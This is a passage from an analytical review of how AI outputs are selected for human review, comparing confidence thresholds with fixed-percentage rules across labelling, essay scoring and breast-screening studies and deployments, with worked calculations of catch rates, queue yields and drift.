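On all three image collections, proportional sampling did worse than no review at all. The weights used in training probably caused this more than the choice of labels did. The training method divides each reviewed label's correction by that label's chance of review, as in the unbiased error-rate estimates described earlier. In the ten-document example, the safest label has a 1.3% chance of review, so an error found there would count 75 times. Such weights give the right result on average, but a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the training. Under thresholding, every reviewed label had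 a 100% chance of review and so a weight of 1. Under exponential weighting, the lowest chance among reviewed labels was typically around 80%.

The 74-point gap on the car images is therefore poor evidence about how many errors each rule catches. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the proportionally sampled labels without the weights, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

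They also describe the weighted training method as unbiased, but thresholding gives unflagged labels no chance of review, so the errors among them stay in the training data. Thresholding did well because those errors had little effect on training. On the car images, switching from GPT-4o to the best available checker raised the new model's accuracy only from 86.00% to 86.21%, although the better checker caught over 40% more errors. Missed errors would matter much more in an office that sends individual labels to customers than they do in training a model on thousands of labels.

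### The "ideal" budget

The review shares in the table come from what Lin and colleagues call the ideal budget, which is one minus the labeller's accuracy. This is the smallest share of labels that people could review and still fix every error. GPT-4o labelled 88.48% of the everyday objects correctly, so the ideal budget was 11.52%.

It would do so only if the scores ranked every wrong label above every correct one. With exactly as many reviews as errors, each false alarm takes the place of a wrong label, so the number of misses equals the number of false alarms. The researchers report the false alarms, and the other counts follow from them:

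| Collection | Wrong labels (and reviews) | Caught with GPT-4o's scores | Caught by random review | Missed with GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 778 | 184 | 74 | 594 |
| Emotion | 586 | 284 | 106 | 302 |
| Irony | 967 | 376 | 327 | 591 |
| Medical scans | 283 | 160 | 85 | 123 |

The catch rate ranged from 24% on cars to 57% on medical scans. On the irony tweets, GPT-4o's scores were hardly better than picking labels at random. On the two larger image collections, reviewing within the budget caught about half the errors.

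Lin and colleagues suggest adding a buffer. With an extra 10% on top of the ideal budget, the new model's accuracy almost matched that of a model trained entirely on human labels in four of the six collections, and came much closer in the other two. This result is again about training, and on most collections the labels themselves were not fully correct until people had reviewed all of them.

Lin and colleagues estimate that labelling 50,000 images of everyday objects would cost $4,000 with people alone, at 8 cents an image, and $600 with ACT and a review share of 10%. But even at the slightly larger ideal budget, about 2,800 of the images would still have wrong labels.

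Lin and colleagues could set the ideal budget because they had the correct answers and so knew the error rate, which an office would have to estimate. They advise other users to measure the labeller's accuracy on a small sample first, but this gives only a rough budget. If 20 labels in a sample of 200 were wrong, the interval for the error rate would be about 6% to 15%, which would put the ideal budget for 8,000 images between 480 and 1,200 reviews. They also propose updating the estimate as reviews come in, but the most doubtful labels are a poor sample for estimating the overall error rate.

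The experiments also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, which inflates the results. On the medical scans, 160 corrections raised the accuracy of the labels from 69.85% to 86.87%. If reviewers had corrected only 80% of the wrong labels in the queue and wrongly changed 5% of the correct ones, accuracy would have reached about 83%.

### Wrong answers left unreviewed

*Risk Is Not Review Value* measures the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which is one minus the catch rate. If there are *B* reviews and *W* wrong answers, and *W* is larger than *B*, this share can't fall below

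1 − B/W

The main test had 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, and 144 reviews. Reviewers could therefore check at most 144 of the wrong answers, leaving at least 60% unreviewed. Ranking the answers by their risk of being wrong left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 80.0% for random review.

Such a small distance from the floor says less about the scores than it seems to. When half of all answers are wrong, a ranking reaches the floor if its top fifth contains no correct answers, even if it orders the rest badly. The paper's test with varying error rates, again at a review share of 20%, is more demanding:

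| Error rate | Floor | Share left unreviewed when ranked by risk | Wrong answers left per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.155 | 8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.184 | 18 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.243 | 36 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.280 | 56 |
| 25% | 0.200 | 0.327 | 82 |
| 30% | 0.333 | 0.401 | 120 |

Up to an error rate of 20%, there are enough reviews to cover every wrong answer, so all misses come from imperfect ranking. At 30%, most misses are unavoidable because wrong answers outnumber reviews. A sixfold rise in the error rate produces about a fifteenfold rise in misses because the catch rate also falls. Among the 800 answers per 1,000 that nobody reviews, the error rate rises from 1% to 15%.

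### Ranking by ease of repair

The paper's main proposal is to rank answers by the expected benefit of a review instead of by risk alone. The score is

risk × ease of repair × severity ÷ cost of review

with the cost set to 1 for every answer. The researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves, starting from 120 facts in public collections of financial reports and scientific claims, and gave each type of error a fixed ease and severity. A wrong number has an ease of 1.00 and a severity of 1, because a reviewer can copy the right number from the source. A claim that overstates its scope has an ease of 0.09 and a severity of 2, because the source may not show how to reword it. An answer with a 90% risk of overstated scope therefore scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16, while one with a 50% risk of a wrong number scores 0.5 and goes first.

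With 144 reviews, this ranking caught almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk. But the paper's rules count about 102 of the errors it caught as repairable, compared with about 43 for the risk ranking. After those repairs, 71.6% of all wrong answers were still wrong or unreviewed, compared with 88.1% under the risk ranking.

How much this matters depends on whether reviewers can withhold answers they can't repair. The paper gives credit only for repairs, so a wrong answer that a reviewer withholds counts as if readers had seen it. If reviewers can withhold answers, the two rankings are practically equal again, at 0.600 and 0.605. The new ranking also increased the severity-weighted share of wrong answers left unreviewed from 0.549 to 0.668, and in one run reviewers saw none of the answers with overstated scope.

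The result also depends on values the researchers chose. They set the ease estimate for each type of error by hand and largely decided by type which errors were repairable, so the estimates used in the ranking were good predictors of which errors could be repaired. When they raised both components of the ease estimate by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% against 88.1%). A language model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect and classify than the five kinds of error the researchers inserted deliberately.

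### Fixed cut-offs on three tasks

Three studies used a fixed cut-off on confidence instead of a budget. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) sorted photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) used language models to judge a chatbot's answers to questions about Vietnamese news. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to label peer reviews of scientific papers as written by a person, written by a person and polished by an AI, or written entirely by an AI.

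| Study | Cut-off | Review share | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya | 0.90 | 88% | 100% (2 of 2) |
| Dang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | under 30% | over 90% |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.40 | about 45% | about 60% |
| Duarte and colleagues | 0.80 | 21% | about 66% (estimate) |

The defect classifier was right on 268 of 270 test images, but its confidence was below 0.90 on 237 of them. Reviewing every image below 0.90 would have meant checking 235 correct labels to find two errors. The classifier's confidence was much too low on the 223 images it scored between 0.60 and 0.90. It averaged 80% on these images but got every one right. Both errors were among the 14 images below 0.60. Reviewing a fixed 10% of the images, the 27 with the lowest confidence, would have caught both.

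That comparison relies on hindsight, and two errors are too few to choose a better cut-off. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya set their cut-off before the test, so the result fairly shows what can happen when someone picks a cautious round number. They also flagged any image whose two most likely labels were less than 0.10 apart in probability. This second condition can never add a case, because if the most likely label has a probability of at least 0.90, the next has at most 0.10, and the gap is at least 0.80.

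Even with so much review, the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the unreviewed labels. All 33 were correct, but with so few, the 95% interval for their accuracy starts at 89.4%.

In the chatbot study, the same cut-off worked much better for GPT-4o mini than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini's scores concentrated its errors in a small review queue. Gemini's did little better than reviewing a random 45% of its answers, which would catch 45% of the errors. Lowering Gemini's cut-off to match GPT-4o mini's smaller workload could only have reduced the share of errors caught.

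Dang and colleagues' method of calculating confidence makes their cut-off hard to reuse in another setting. The judge model splits its assessment into steps, gives each step a confidence, and multiplies them. With a cut-off of 0.40, an answer assessed in three steps at 0.83 each passes with 0.57, but an answer assessed in five such steps scores 0.39 and goes to review. Changing the number of steps can therefore change the share of answers sent to review, even if the confidence in each step stays the same. In the experiments, allowing more steps generally sent more answers to review.

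Dang and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand, using the same 300 answers on which they report its results. If about 50 of the labels were wrong, a catch rate of 90% would have a 95% interval from roughly 79% to 96%. Choosing a cut-off because it does well on those answers also inflates the catch rate. They propose using a small separate sample to set the cut-off in future.

Duarte and colleagues report the accuracy of the released classifications but not the catch rate. Their class sizes and per-class accuracy imply that about 12.3% of all classifications were wrong. At a cut-off of 0.80, the system released 79% of classifications with 94.7% accuracy, so released errors made up 0.79 × 0.053, or 4.2%, of all classifications. The remaining errors, about two-thirds of them, made up 8.1% of all classifications and must have been flagged for review, so about 39% of the flagged classifications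 were wrong.

The most common error, labelling a human review as AI-polished, became much rarer among the released classifications. However, Duarte and colleagues read these results from a curve of possible cut-offs for their test data, so they too show how a cut-off performed on data already examined, not how well someone could have chosen it beforehand.

### Comparisons at the same review share

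A rule that flags more outputs will usually catch more errors, so a fair comparison of rules holds the share of outputs reviewed constant. Research on "check sets" does this by studying which outputs people should see when their time is limited. Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, used tweets about disasters. A language model classifies the tweets and passes the ones it is least confident about to a disaster manager.

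*Risk Is Not Review Value* notes that dela Cruz and colleagues report effective accuracy, meaning accuracy after people have checked the set. With perfect reviewers, this equals

1 − error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Effective accuracy describes the result the manager gets, but it combines the quality of the classifier with the quality of the selection. A model with 10% errors and a catch rate of 50% has an effective accuracy of 95%, as does a model with 6% errors and a catch rate of 17%.

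One rule can look much better than another when the two send different shares of predictions to review. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared rules for reviewing images of the retina, in which a model marks each pixel as blood vessel or background. The first rule was a threshold chosen on four separate images. The second flagged a fixed percentage of the pixels in each image. The third was a threshold on a different score, which is uncertainty multiplied by how close the model's probability is to 0.5.

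The figures below are for the better of two uncertainty measures, which is based on how much the model's answer changes when the image is flipped or rotated. Maganti reports how much the error rate fell among released pixels, and the catch rate can be calculated from that.

| Rule | Review share | Fall in error rate among released pixels | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% | 61% |
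| Fixed percentage of each image | 25.0% | 79.5% | 85% |
| Threshold on the combined score | 12.1% | 55.1% | 60% |

The fixed percentage catches 24 more of every 100 errors than the plain threshold, but it flags almost twice as many pixels. Only about 13 of every 100 additional pixels are errors, compared with 30 of every 100 pixels flagged by the plain threshold.

Maganti also compared the rules at equal review shares. The combined score did best at shares of 5% to 10%, and flagging the same percentage of each image did best at 20% to 30%. Maganti's explanation is that the combined score uses a small review share on the riskiest pixels, while the fixed percentage ensures that a larger share reaches every image.

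The second finding seems to conflict with the calculation in which one cut-off across several batches beat an equal percentage of each, possibly because that calculation relied on comparable scores. The model's uncertainty may be higher on some images than others for reasons unrelated to errors. The test set had only 20 images, and Maganti warns that the point at which one rule overtakes another may not hold on larger collections.

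The combined score changes how pixels are ranked but leaves the method for setting the cut-off unchanged. For example, two pixels with the same uncertainty of 0.05 would have combined scores of 0.048 and 0.008 if the model gave them vessel probabilities of 0.52 and 0.92. A fixed-percentage rule could also use this score, which Maganti suggests as a next step but did not test.

### Error rates that change after the rule is set

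Few of these experiments change the error rate after fixing the rule, though this is when the threshold rule and the fixed-percentage rule differ most. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, for example, came close by adding blur, noise and brightness changes to their steel images, which reduced accuracy from 99% to 88% with mild damage and to 39% with moderate damage. They don't report how many of the damaged images fell below the 0.90 cut-off, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold would have sent the new errors to review. A fixed percentage that sent 27 images to review would leave at least 6 of the 33 errors unreviewed under mild damage and at least 139 of the 166 under moderate damage.

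Duarte and colleagues also tested their classifier on reviews from AI models that were not in its training data. It recognised 67% of the fully AI-written reviews, down from 91%, and tended to label the others AI-polished. The results again don't include the share of predictions that would be sent to people at the 0.80 cut-off. If the classifier made these new mistakes with high confidence, most of them would have passed the cut-off without a person checking them.

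Maganti's study has the most direct evidence on whether review stays reliable on unfamiliar data, and Maganti concludes that it does. On retinal images from two other collections, the model marked vessels less accurately, but its uncertainty ranked errors almost as well as before, with AUROC values of 0.846 and 0.835 compared with 0.850. This supports a fixed-percentage rule. A threshold also needs the scores to stay on the same scale, which these figures don't measure.

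Reviewing a fixed percentage of each image helped less when the images were artificially damaged. On clean images, the error rate among released pixels was 45.6% lower than without review. With slight noise and blur, it was only 7.9% lower, and the AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.648. With severe damage, the error rate was 25.0% lower than without review.

Maganti proposes checking the AUROC on a small labelled sample after deployment and switching from flagging pixels to flagging whole images if it falls below about 0.70. Both kinds of damage would have triggered that switch. But in repeated tests on ordinary images, the AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.83 depending on which images were sampled, so a small sample could trigger the switch or fail to trigger it by chance.

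## Records of essay scoring and breast screening in use

An organisation that uses AI every day keeps getting new inputs after it sets its review rule. Its records show how many outputs the rule flags each week and whether that number matches the plan. Such records exist for school essay scoring and breast cancer screening.

### The least confident tenth of each batch

Measurement Incorporated, an American company that scores school tests, uses a fixed-percentage rule. Its software gives each written answer a score and a confidence value. In each batch, the company sends the roughly 10% of answers with the lowest confidence to human raters. Answers arrive over several weeks as pupils finish their tests, so ranking them all together would mean holding back results until the last answer came in. Taking a tenth of each batch also gives the raters a steady workload.

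In October 2025, the company's researchers compared this rule with one that ranks all the answers as a single batch. They used ten test questions with about 71,000 to 74,000 answers each. Both rules flagged the same number of answers to each question, so the F1 score is the share of one rule's flagged answers that the other also flagged. It ranged from 91.0% to 98.1%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.901 to 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The correction for chance matters because two unrelated rules that each flagged a tenth of the answers would still treat about 82% of them alike.

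| | Question with the most agreement | Question with the least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 73,928 | 71,140 |
| Answers flagged by each rule | 7,605 | 6,796 |
| F1 | 98.1% | 91.0% |
| Kappa | 0.979 | 0.901 |
| Answers flagged by only one rule (calculated) | about 290 | about 1,220 |

So on the worst question, about 610 answers would go to a human rater under the population rule but not the batch rule, and about 610 others would go to one only under the batch rule. Together they make up 1.7% of all answers to that question.

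The researchers call the population rule "absolute", but it is a fixed-percentage rule with one very large batch. It isn't a threshold rule, because nobody can know its cut-off until every answer is in. The comparison shows how much the batches differed within one set of answers, but not how well a cut-off from one year would work in the next, which an office would need to know before choosing a threshold.

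Two of the statistical tests add less than they seem to. McNemar's test compares the number of answers that only the first rule flags with the number that only the second rule flags. If both rules flag the same total, those two numbers are equal, so the test would find no difference even if the rules had no flagged answers in common. With the usual correction, the statistic is then 1 divided by the number of disagreements, which gives the values the researchers report, about 0.001 on the worst question and 0.003 on the best.

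The largest gap between the two confidence distributions was 0.090, on the worst question. The gap is widest at the population cut-off, where it equals the share of flagged answers on which the rules differ. That share is 1 minus the F1 score, so the gap is the same finding in another form.

The batch rule flagged answers with slightly higher confidence than the population rule did. Depending on the question, a randomly drawn answer from the batch rule's flagged set would have higher confidence than one from the population rule's set between 50.1% and 54.3% of the time. The difference could only go in this direction, because the population rule flags the least confident answers by definition.

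If the batch rule on the worst question had passed over only borderline answers, the figure would have been about 50.4%. It was 54.3%, so the 610 answers the rule passed over must have been, on average, about as doubtful as a typical flagged answer. On the best question, nearly all the answers it passed over were close to the cut-off. Some batches of answers to the worst question were probably much more doubtful than the rest, or too small for a tenth of their answers to be a meaningful number.

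The study did not measure whether any of the flagged scores were wrong, so it can't show which rule catches more errors. As in the worked calculation, that depends on whether a given confidence corresponds to the same chance of error in every batch. Human scores for the roughly 1,220 disputed answers would show which rule catches more on that question. The company may already have half of these scores, since it sends the answers flagged by its batch rule to raters.

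### Suspicion scores in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and recall women with suspicious findings for more tests. Software can now also score each mammogram for suspicion of cancer. This score is different from an uncertainty score. A mammogram that the software predicts with near certainty to show a tumour gets a high suspicion score but would get a low uncertainty score.

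The arithmetic of review shares also applies to breast screening, with cancers in place of wrong outputs. The catch rate is then the share of cancers that the software flags, and the queue yield is the share of flagged women who have cancer. In practice, though, radiologists usually still read the mammograms that the software doesn't flag, and flagging determines how many people look at an image or how soon they do.

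Several programmes have used Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Its maker uses past data to set the boundaries between scores so that each score should cover about a tenth of screening examinations. A clinic that gives extra attention to examinations with a score of 10 is therefore using a threshold based on a percentile, as the Texas school tests did.

The score groups are only roughly equal in size when the software scores new images. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) tested an early version on 9,581 mammograms from Malmö. The five lowest scores covered 53.0% of the mammograms instead of 50%, with each score covering between 8.6% and 13.3%. Mammograms with these scores included 7 of the 68 cancers that radiologists had found, and a panel judged six of the seven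 clearly visible. The split was much less even in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), where the lowest of ten score levels covered 21.9% of 13,896 examinations.

### The Swedish trial

A randomised trial in Sweden tested a percentile cut-off. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with the AI system Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram that Transpara scored below 10, and two read each one it scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks showing suspicious areas.

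Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added two years of follow-up, which let them count interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between a screening that found nothing and the next scheduled one.

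| | AI-supported screening | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. With 44.2% fewer readings, the AI group had higher sensitivity and equal specificity. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the trial's preset limit of 1.20, which rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not establish a decrease.

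The trial is strong evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence about the cut-off, because it compared a single way of using the software with not using it. It can't show whether the procedure would have worked better with second readings for 5% or 15% of the women, or with a true fixed percentage. One unaided radiologist would probably find fewer cancers than two, so the 76 extra cancers more likely came from the scores and marks that radiologists saw than from the rule for second readings.

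The share of women who got a second reading was also below the planned 10%, because only 3,800 mammograms, or 7.2%, had a score of 10. If the share had been 10%, radiologists would have made about 1,500 more readings, and the saving would have been 42.8%. The trial also flagged mammograms with scores above 9.8 as extra high risk. The researchers had chosen that cut-off from the scores of the local screening population to pick out the top 1%, but it flagged 1.2%.

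The drift in the second-reading share probably did little harm, because cancers were rare just below the cut-off. In the trial's 2023 safety analysis, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by score:

| Score | Share of women | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
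|---|---|---|---|
| 10, extra high risk | 1.2% | 136 | 278 |
| 10, others | 6.0% | 72 | 30 |
| 8 or 9 | 15.9% | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1 to 7 | 76.2% | 6 | 0.2 |

Second readings for a full tenth would have covered about 1,100 more of these women, nearly all with scores of 8 or 9. At that group's rate of 4.7 detected cancers per 1,000, the additional women would account for about five detected cancers, or somewhat more if those with the highest scores were chosen first. A single radiologist had already found those cancers, so a second reader could only have added ones that the first had missed.

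### Planned and actual review shares

A public hospital in San Francisco used a percentile cut-off to decide which women could get their mammogram results at once (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*). Women there normally went home before a radiologist read their mammograms. Mirai, a free model, estimated from each mammogram how likely the woman was to have breast cancer within a year. On one or two days a week, women who scored above the cut-off could have their mammogram read immediately and any follow-up imaging the same day. The median wait for a result was 13 minutes, compared with 192 minutes for high-risk women on other days.

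The team set the cut-off to flag the top 10%, using 114,229 of the hospital's past mammograms. Over seven months, the model flagged 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%. Chung and colleagues describe this as close to the plan and contrast it with an earlier project by Friedewald and colleagues, in which a cut-off meant to flag 14% of women flagged 29%.

| Cut-off | Basis | Planned share | Actual share | Actual ÷ planned |
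|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial, second reading | Maker's past data | 10% | 7.2% | 0.7 |
| Swedish trial, extra high risk | Local scores | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Chung and colleagues | Past local mammograms | 10% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| Friedewald and colleagues | Past mammograms | 14% | 29% | 2.1 |

In San Francisco, 110 more women were flagged than planned, which is too large a difference to be chance. But the hospital had been screening about 31 women a day, so staff had roughly four flagged women a day to handle instead of three. At a clinic of the same size, Friedewald's cut-off would have flagged about nine women a day instead of four, which could easily be too many for the staff.

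A threshold can also flag the right number of women on average but too many or too few on a given day. If 31 women are screened each day and each has a 12.7% chance of being flagged, chance alone would produce eight or more flagged women on about one day in 28, and none or one on about one day in 12. The San Francisco team mostly coped with this variation. Of the 100 women who accepted the offer, 94 had their mammograms read immediately, and staff were too busy in only four cases. Of the 31 who needed more imaging, 26 had it the same day.

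Selecting a fixed percentage of each day's mammograms would have avoided the uneven daily numbers, but the hospital had to decide about each woman before she left. Other programmes have more time. At the London services that tested Google's software, Kelly and colleagues found a median of about two days between mammogram and first human reading, so a service could rank a whole day's mammograms without delaying anyone.

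The yield in San Francisco also differed from the plan. The team had estimated about 60 cancers per 1,000 flagged women, but radiologists found 17 cancers among all 525 flagged women, or 32 per 1,000. The 100 women who accepted faster care had six cancers, which matches the estimated rate, but the match is partly luck. An office that plans its staffing around an expected review share and yield can therefore be wrong about both.

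In London, the first cut-offs flagged so many women that the team replaced them after about two weeks. The team aimed for a flag rate no more than two percentage points above the share of women the first human reader recalled. It also set a limit on the number of cases in which readers would need someone to settle a disagreement.

| | First reader's recall rate | Highest acceptable AI rate | Actual AI rate |
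|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, first cut-off | 3.8% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, new cut-off | 4.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, first cut-off | 5.3% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, new cut-off | 4.7% | 6.7% | 10% |

The new cut-off worked as intended at service 1, but at service 2 the AI's rate was 10%, still 3.3 points above the limit. Part of that gap arose because the human readers at service 2 recalled fewer women in the later weeks, which lowered the limit from 7.3% to 6.7%. But the AI's rate was also well above the old limit, and it was an average over 3,726 women, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

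Two weeks of data may be a poor basis for a new cut-off when the women being screened change from week to week. Kelly and colleagues report large weekly swings for both the software and the human readers, and a higher cancer rate after the change than before it. A service that responds to each swing could be adjusting its cut-off to random variation, but waiting longer will keep a bad cut-off in use for longer. The London team could experiment safely because the software had no effect on anyone's care.

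### Different machines

Some of the drift comes from X-ray machines whose images shift the scores. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* measured this with 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss programme that used machines from three makers. The study simulated the software deciding alone, so its results do not show the software in actual use.

On a scale from 0 to 100, mammograms from the Philips machines had a median score of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. Among women with cancer, the median score was 28 on the Philips machines and about 75 on the others.

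The researchers first chose a single cut-off of 23 for all the machines, then a separate one for each machine. The table counts only cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

| Machine | Flagged with the common cut-off | Cancers not flagged | Own cut-off | Flagged with its own cut-off | Cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |
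| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| All | 18.6% | 16 of 115 | | 12.7% | 14 of 115 |

With the common cut-off, the software flagged 18.6% of mammograms overall, but the share differed nearly fivefold between machines, and three-quarters of the unflagged cancers were on the machine with the smallest share. Separate cut-offs reduced the number of reviews by about 1,300 and flagged two more cancers. The reduction in reviews is the more reliable result because it is based on thousands of mammograms. The researchers had too few cancers to choose the cut-offs on one set of women and test them on another, so the two extra cancers could be luck. Even with a separate cut-off for the Philips machines, the software failed to flag about a quarter of the cancers on them.

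The researchers chose each cut-off to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which implicitly sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed cancer. For all 22,673 mammograms, which include 130 known cancers (15 of them interval cancers), that number is 173. With separate cut-offs, it depends on how many cancers each machine's records happen to contain, and comes to 158 for Siemens and 244 for GE. This difference may be one reason why the GE cut-off flags a larger share, but a missed cancer is equally bad on either machine.

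A programme could instead flag the same percentage of mammograms from each machine. It would need only the scores, so it could start within days of installing a new machine, whereas to set a cut-off based on sensitivity it would have to wait until cancers had been diagnosed. Using the same percentage makes sense if each machine screens similar women, but it would be wrong for a machine at a clinic that mostly sees women at high risk.

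### Women with earlier breast surgery

The same cut-off can also produce very different queues for different groups of patients at one clinic. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, an American university hospital that uses Transpara. They compared women with past breast surgery, women with a biopsy clip (a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a tissue sample) and women with neither. The hospital's version of Transpara scored mammograms on a scale up to 98 and rated scores of 75 and above as elevated.

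| | Neither | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Share with an elevated score | 3.1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Cancers radiologists found per 1,000 elevated scores | 136 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Share of cancers with an elevated score | 49.4% | 42.9% | 40.0% |

The software flagged women with earlier surgery twice as often, and radiologists found about a third as many cancers among those it flagged. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so almost all the extra flags were false alarms. In some cases, the software had marked the clip or an old surgical scar.

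In the equation for queue yield, doubling the review share halves the yield if nothing else changes. Most of the remaining fall comes from lower catch rates, but these are based on few cancers (9 of 21 caught in the surgery group and 8 of 20 in the clip group), so the true rates could easily be the same as for other women.

A fixed percentage for the whole clinic would not solve this problem. The software flagged 3.8% of all the mammograms, and a rule that took the top 3.8% would pick the same women. Of those, 35% would have had surgery or a clip, although women with that history make up only 21% of the total. The scores rank women from different groups in the wrong order, just as a model's confidence can rank handwritten and typed forms wrongly, and moving a single cut-off can't change that order.

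The clinic could instead set a separate cut-off or percentage for each group. Flagging 3.1% of women with earlier surgery instead of 6.2% would halve the flags in that group, but 21 cancers are too few to tell how many of the nine flagged ones would no longer be flagged. To choose that cut-off well, the clinic would need several years of records, or records from many clinics. Until then, it could keep the common cut-off and tell radiologists that an elevated score means less for these women, which is close to what Ambinder and colleagues recommend.

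### Cancers that the software did not flag

A clinic can count its flagged mammograms the day they are flagged, so all these records are good evidence about drift in workload. Evidence about misses takes much longer to collect, because a missed cancer is found when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, which in the UK is three years later.

The length of follow-up can change the catch rate enormously. Before the London deployment, Kelly and colleagues tested Google's software on 115,973 older mammograms, with 39 months of records on what happened afterwards. They counted cancers in three groups, and the number flagged in each group can be worked out from the rates they report:

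| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged by the software | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| Before the next screening | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | about 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

Every row uses the same software, cut-offs and mammograms. A hospital that counted only the cancers found at the original screening would report a catch rate of 91.3%, and one that followed the women for 39 months would report 54.1%. The first figure is too high because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. The second probably counts as missed some cancers that no rule could have caught, because they had not yet formed or were too small for anyone to see.

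In the San Francisco study, the model flagged 17 of the 25 cancers found at screening (68%). With so few cancers, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 85%. The team followed some women for only three months and did not count cancers diagnosed later. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their study was too small to compare later cancers between the groups. Three months is a reasonable period for their main aim, which was faster diagnosis.

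At Johns Hopkins, a year of follow-up added 18 cancers to the 187 that radiologists had found at screening. Only one of the 18 had an elevated score, compared with 97 of the 187, so including them lowers the share of cancers with an elevated score from 52% to 48%. Nine of the 18 were found because women at high risk also had MRI scans, and the hospital might have taken longer to find them otherwise.

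Short follow-up can also make a software update look better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a scoring system on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, which would halve the number of such cancers outside the top group. The share of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A programme that judged the update only by the cancers its radiologists had found would see a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better at identifying the cancers they had missed.

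The review rule can also distort the records. In the Swedish trial's safety analysis, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group, or 85%, had a score of 10. But two radiologists read the mammograms with that score and only one read the others, so a cancer with a lower score was less likely to be found. The true share was probably below 85%. The randomised comparison avoids this problem because Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers in both groups whatever their scores, but few organisations could run a trial with 100,000 people to check a cut-off.

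Finding wrong scores on unflagged essay answers requires a random audit because, unlike interval cancers, these errors cause no symptoms, and the pupil may never question the score.

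## How the mix of the review queue affects reviewers

A flagged error gets corrected only if the reviewer notices it. Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers fix every wrong label they read, and the cost formula allows for their mistakes only through a constant, *r*. In practice, the number of errors people notice may depend on how common errors are in the queue and how long the queue is. The two rules produce very different queues from the batches in the worked calculation:

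| Batch | Threshold: labels in queue | Threshold: queue yield | Percentage: labels in queue | Percentage: queue yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 100 | 30% | 100 | 30% |
| B (harder inputs) | 500 | 35% | 100 | 50% |
| C (easier inputs) | 50 | 30% | 100 | 16% |
| D (scores lowered) | 1,000 | 4.8% | 100 | 30% |

Under the fixed-percentage rule, the share of errors in the review queue depends on how difficult the batch is. Under the threshold rule, that share stays near 30% while the scores are calibrated. When the scores shift, as in batch D, reviewers get a very long queue with hardly any errors.

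### Rare targets in visual search

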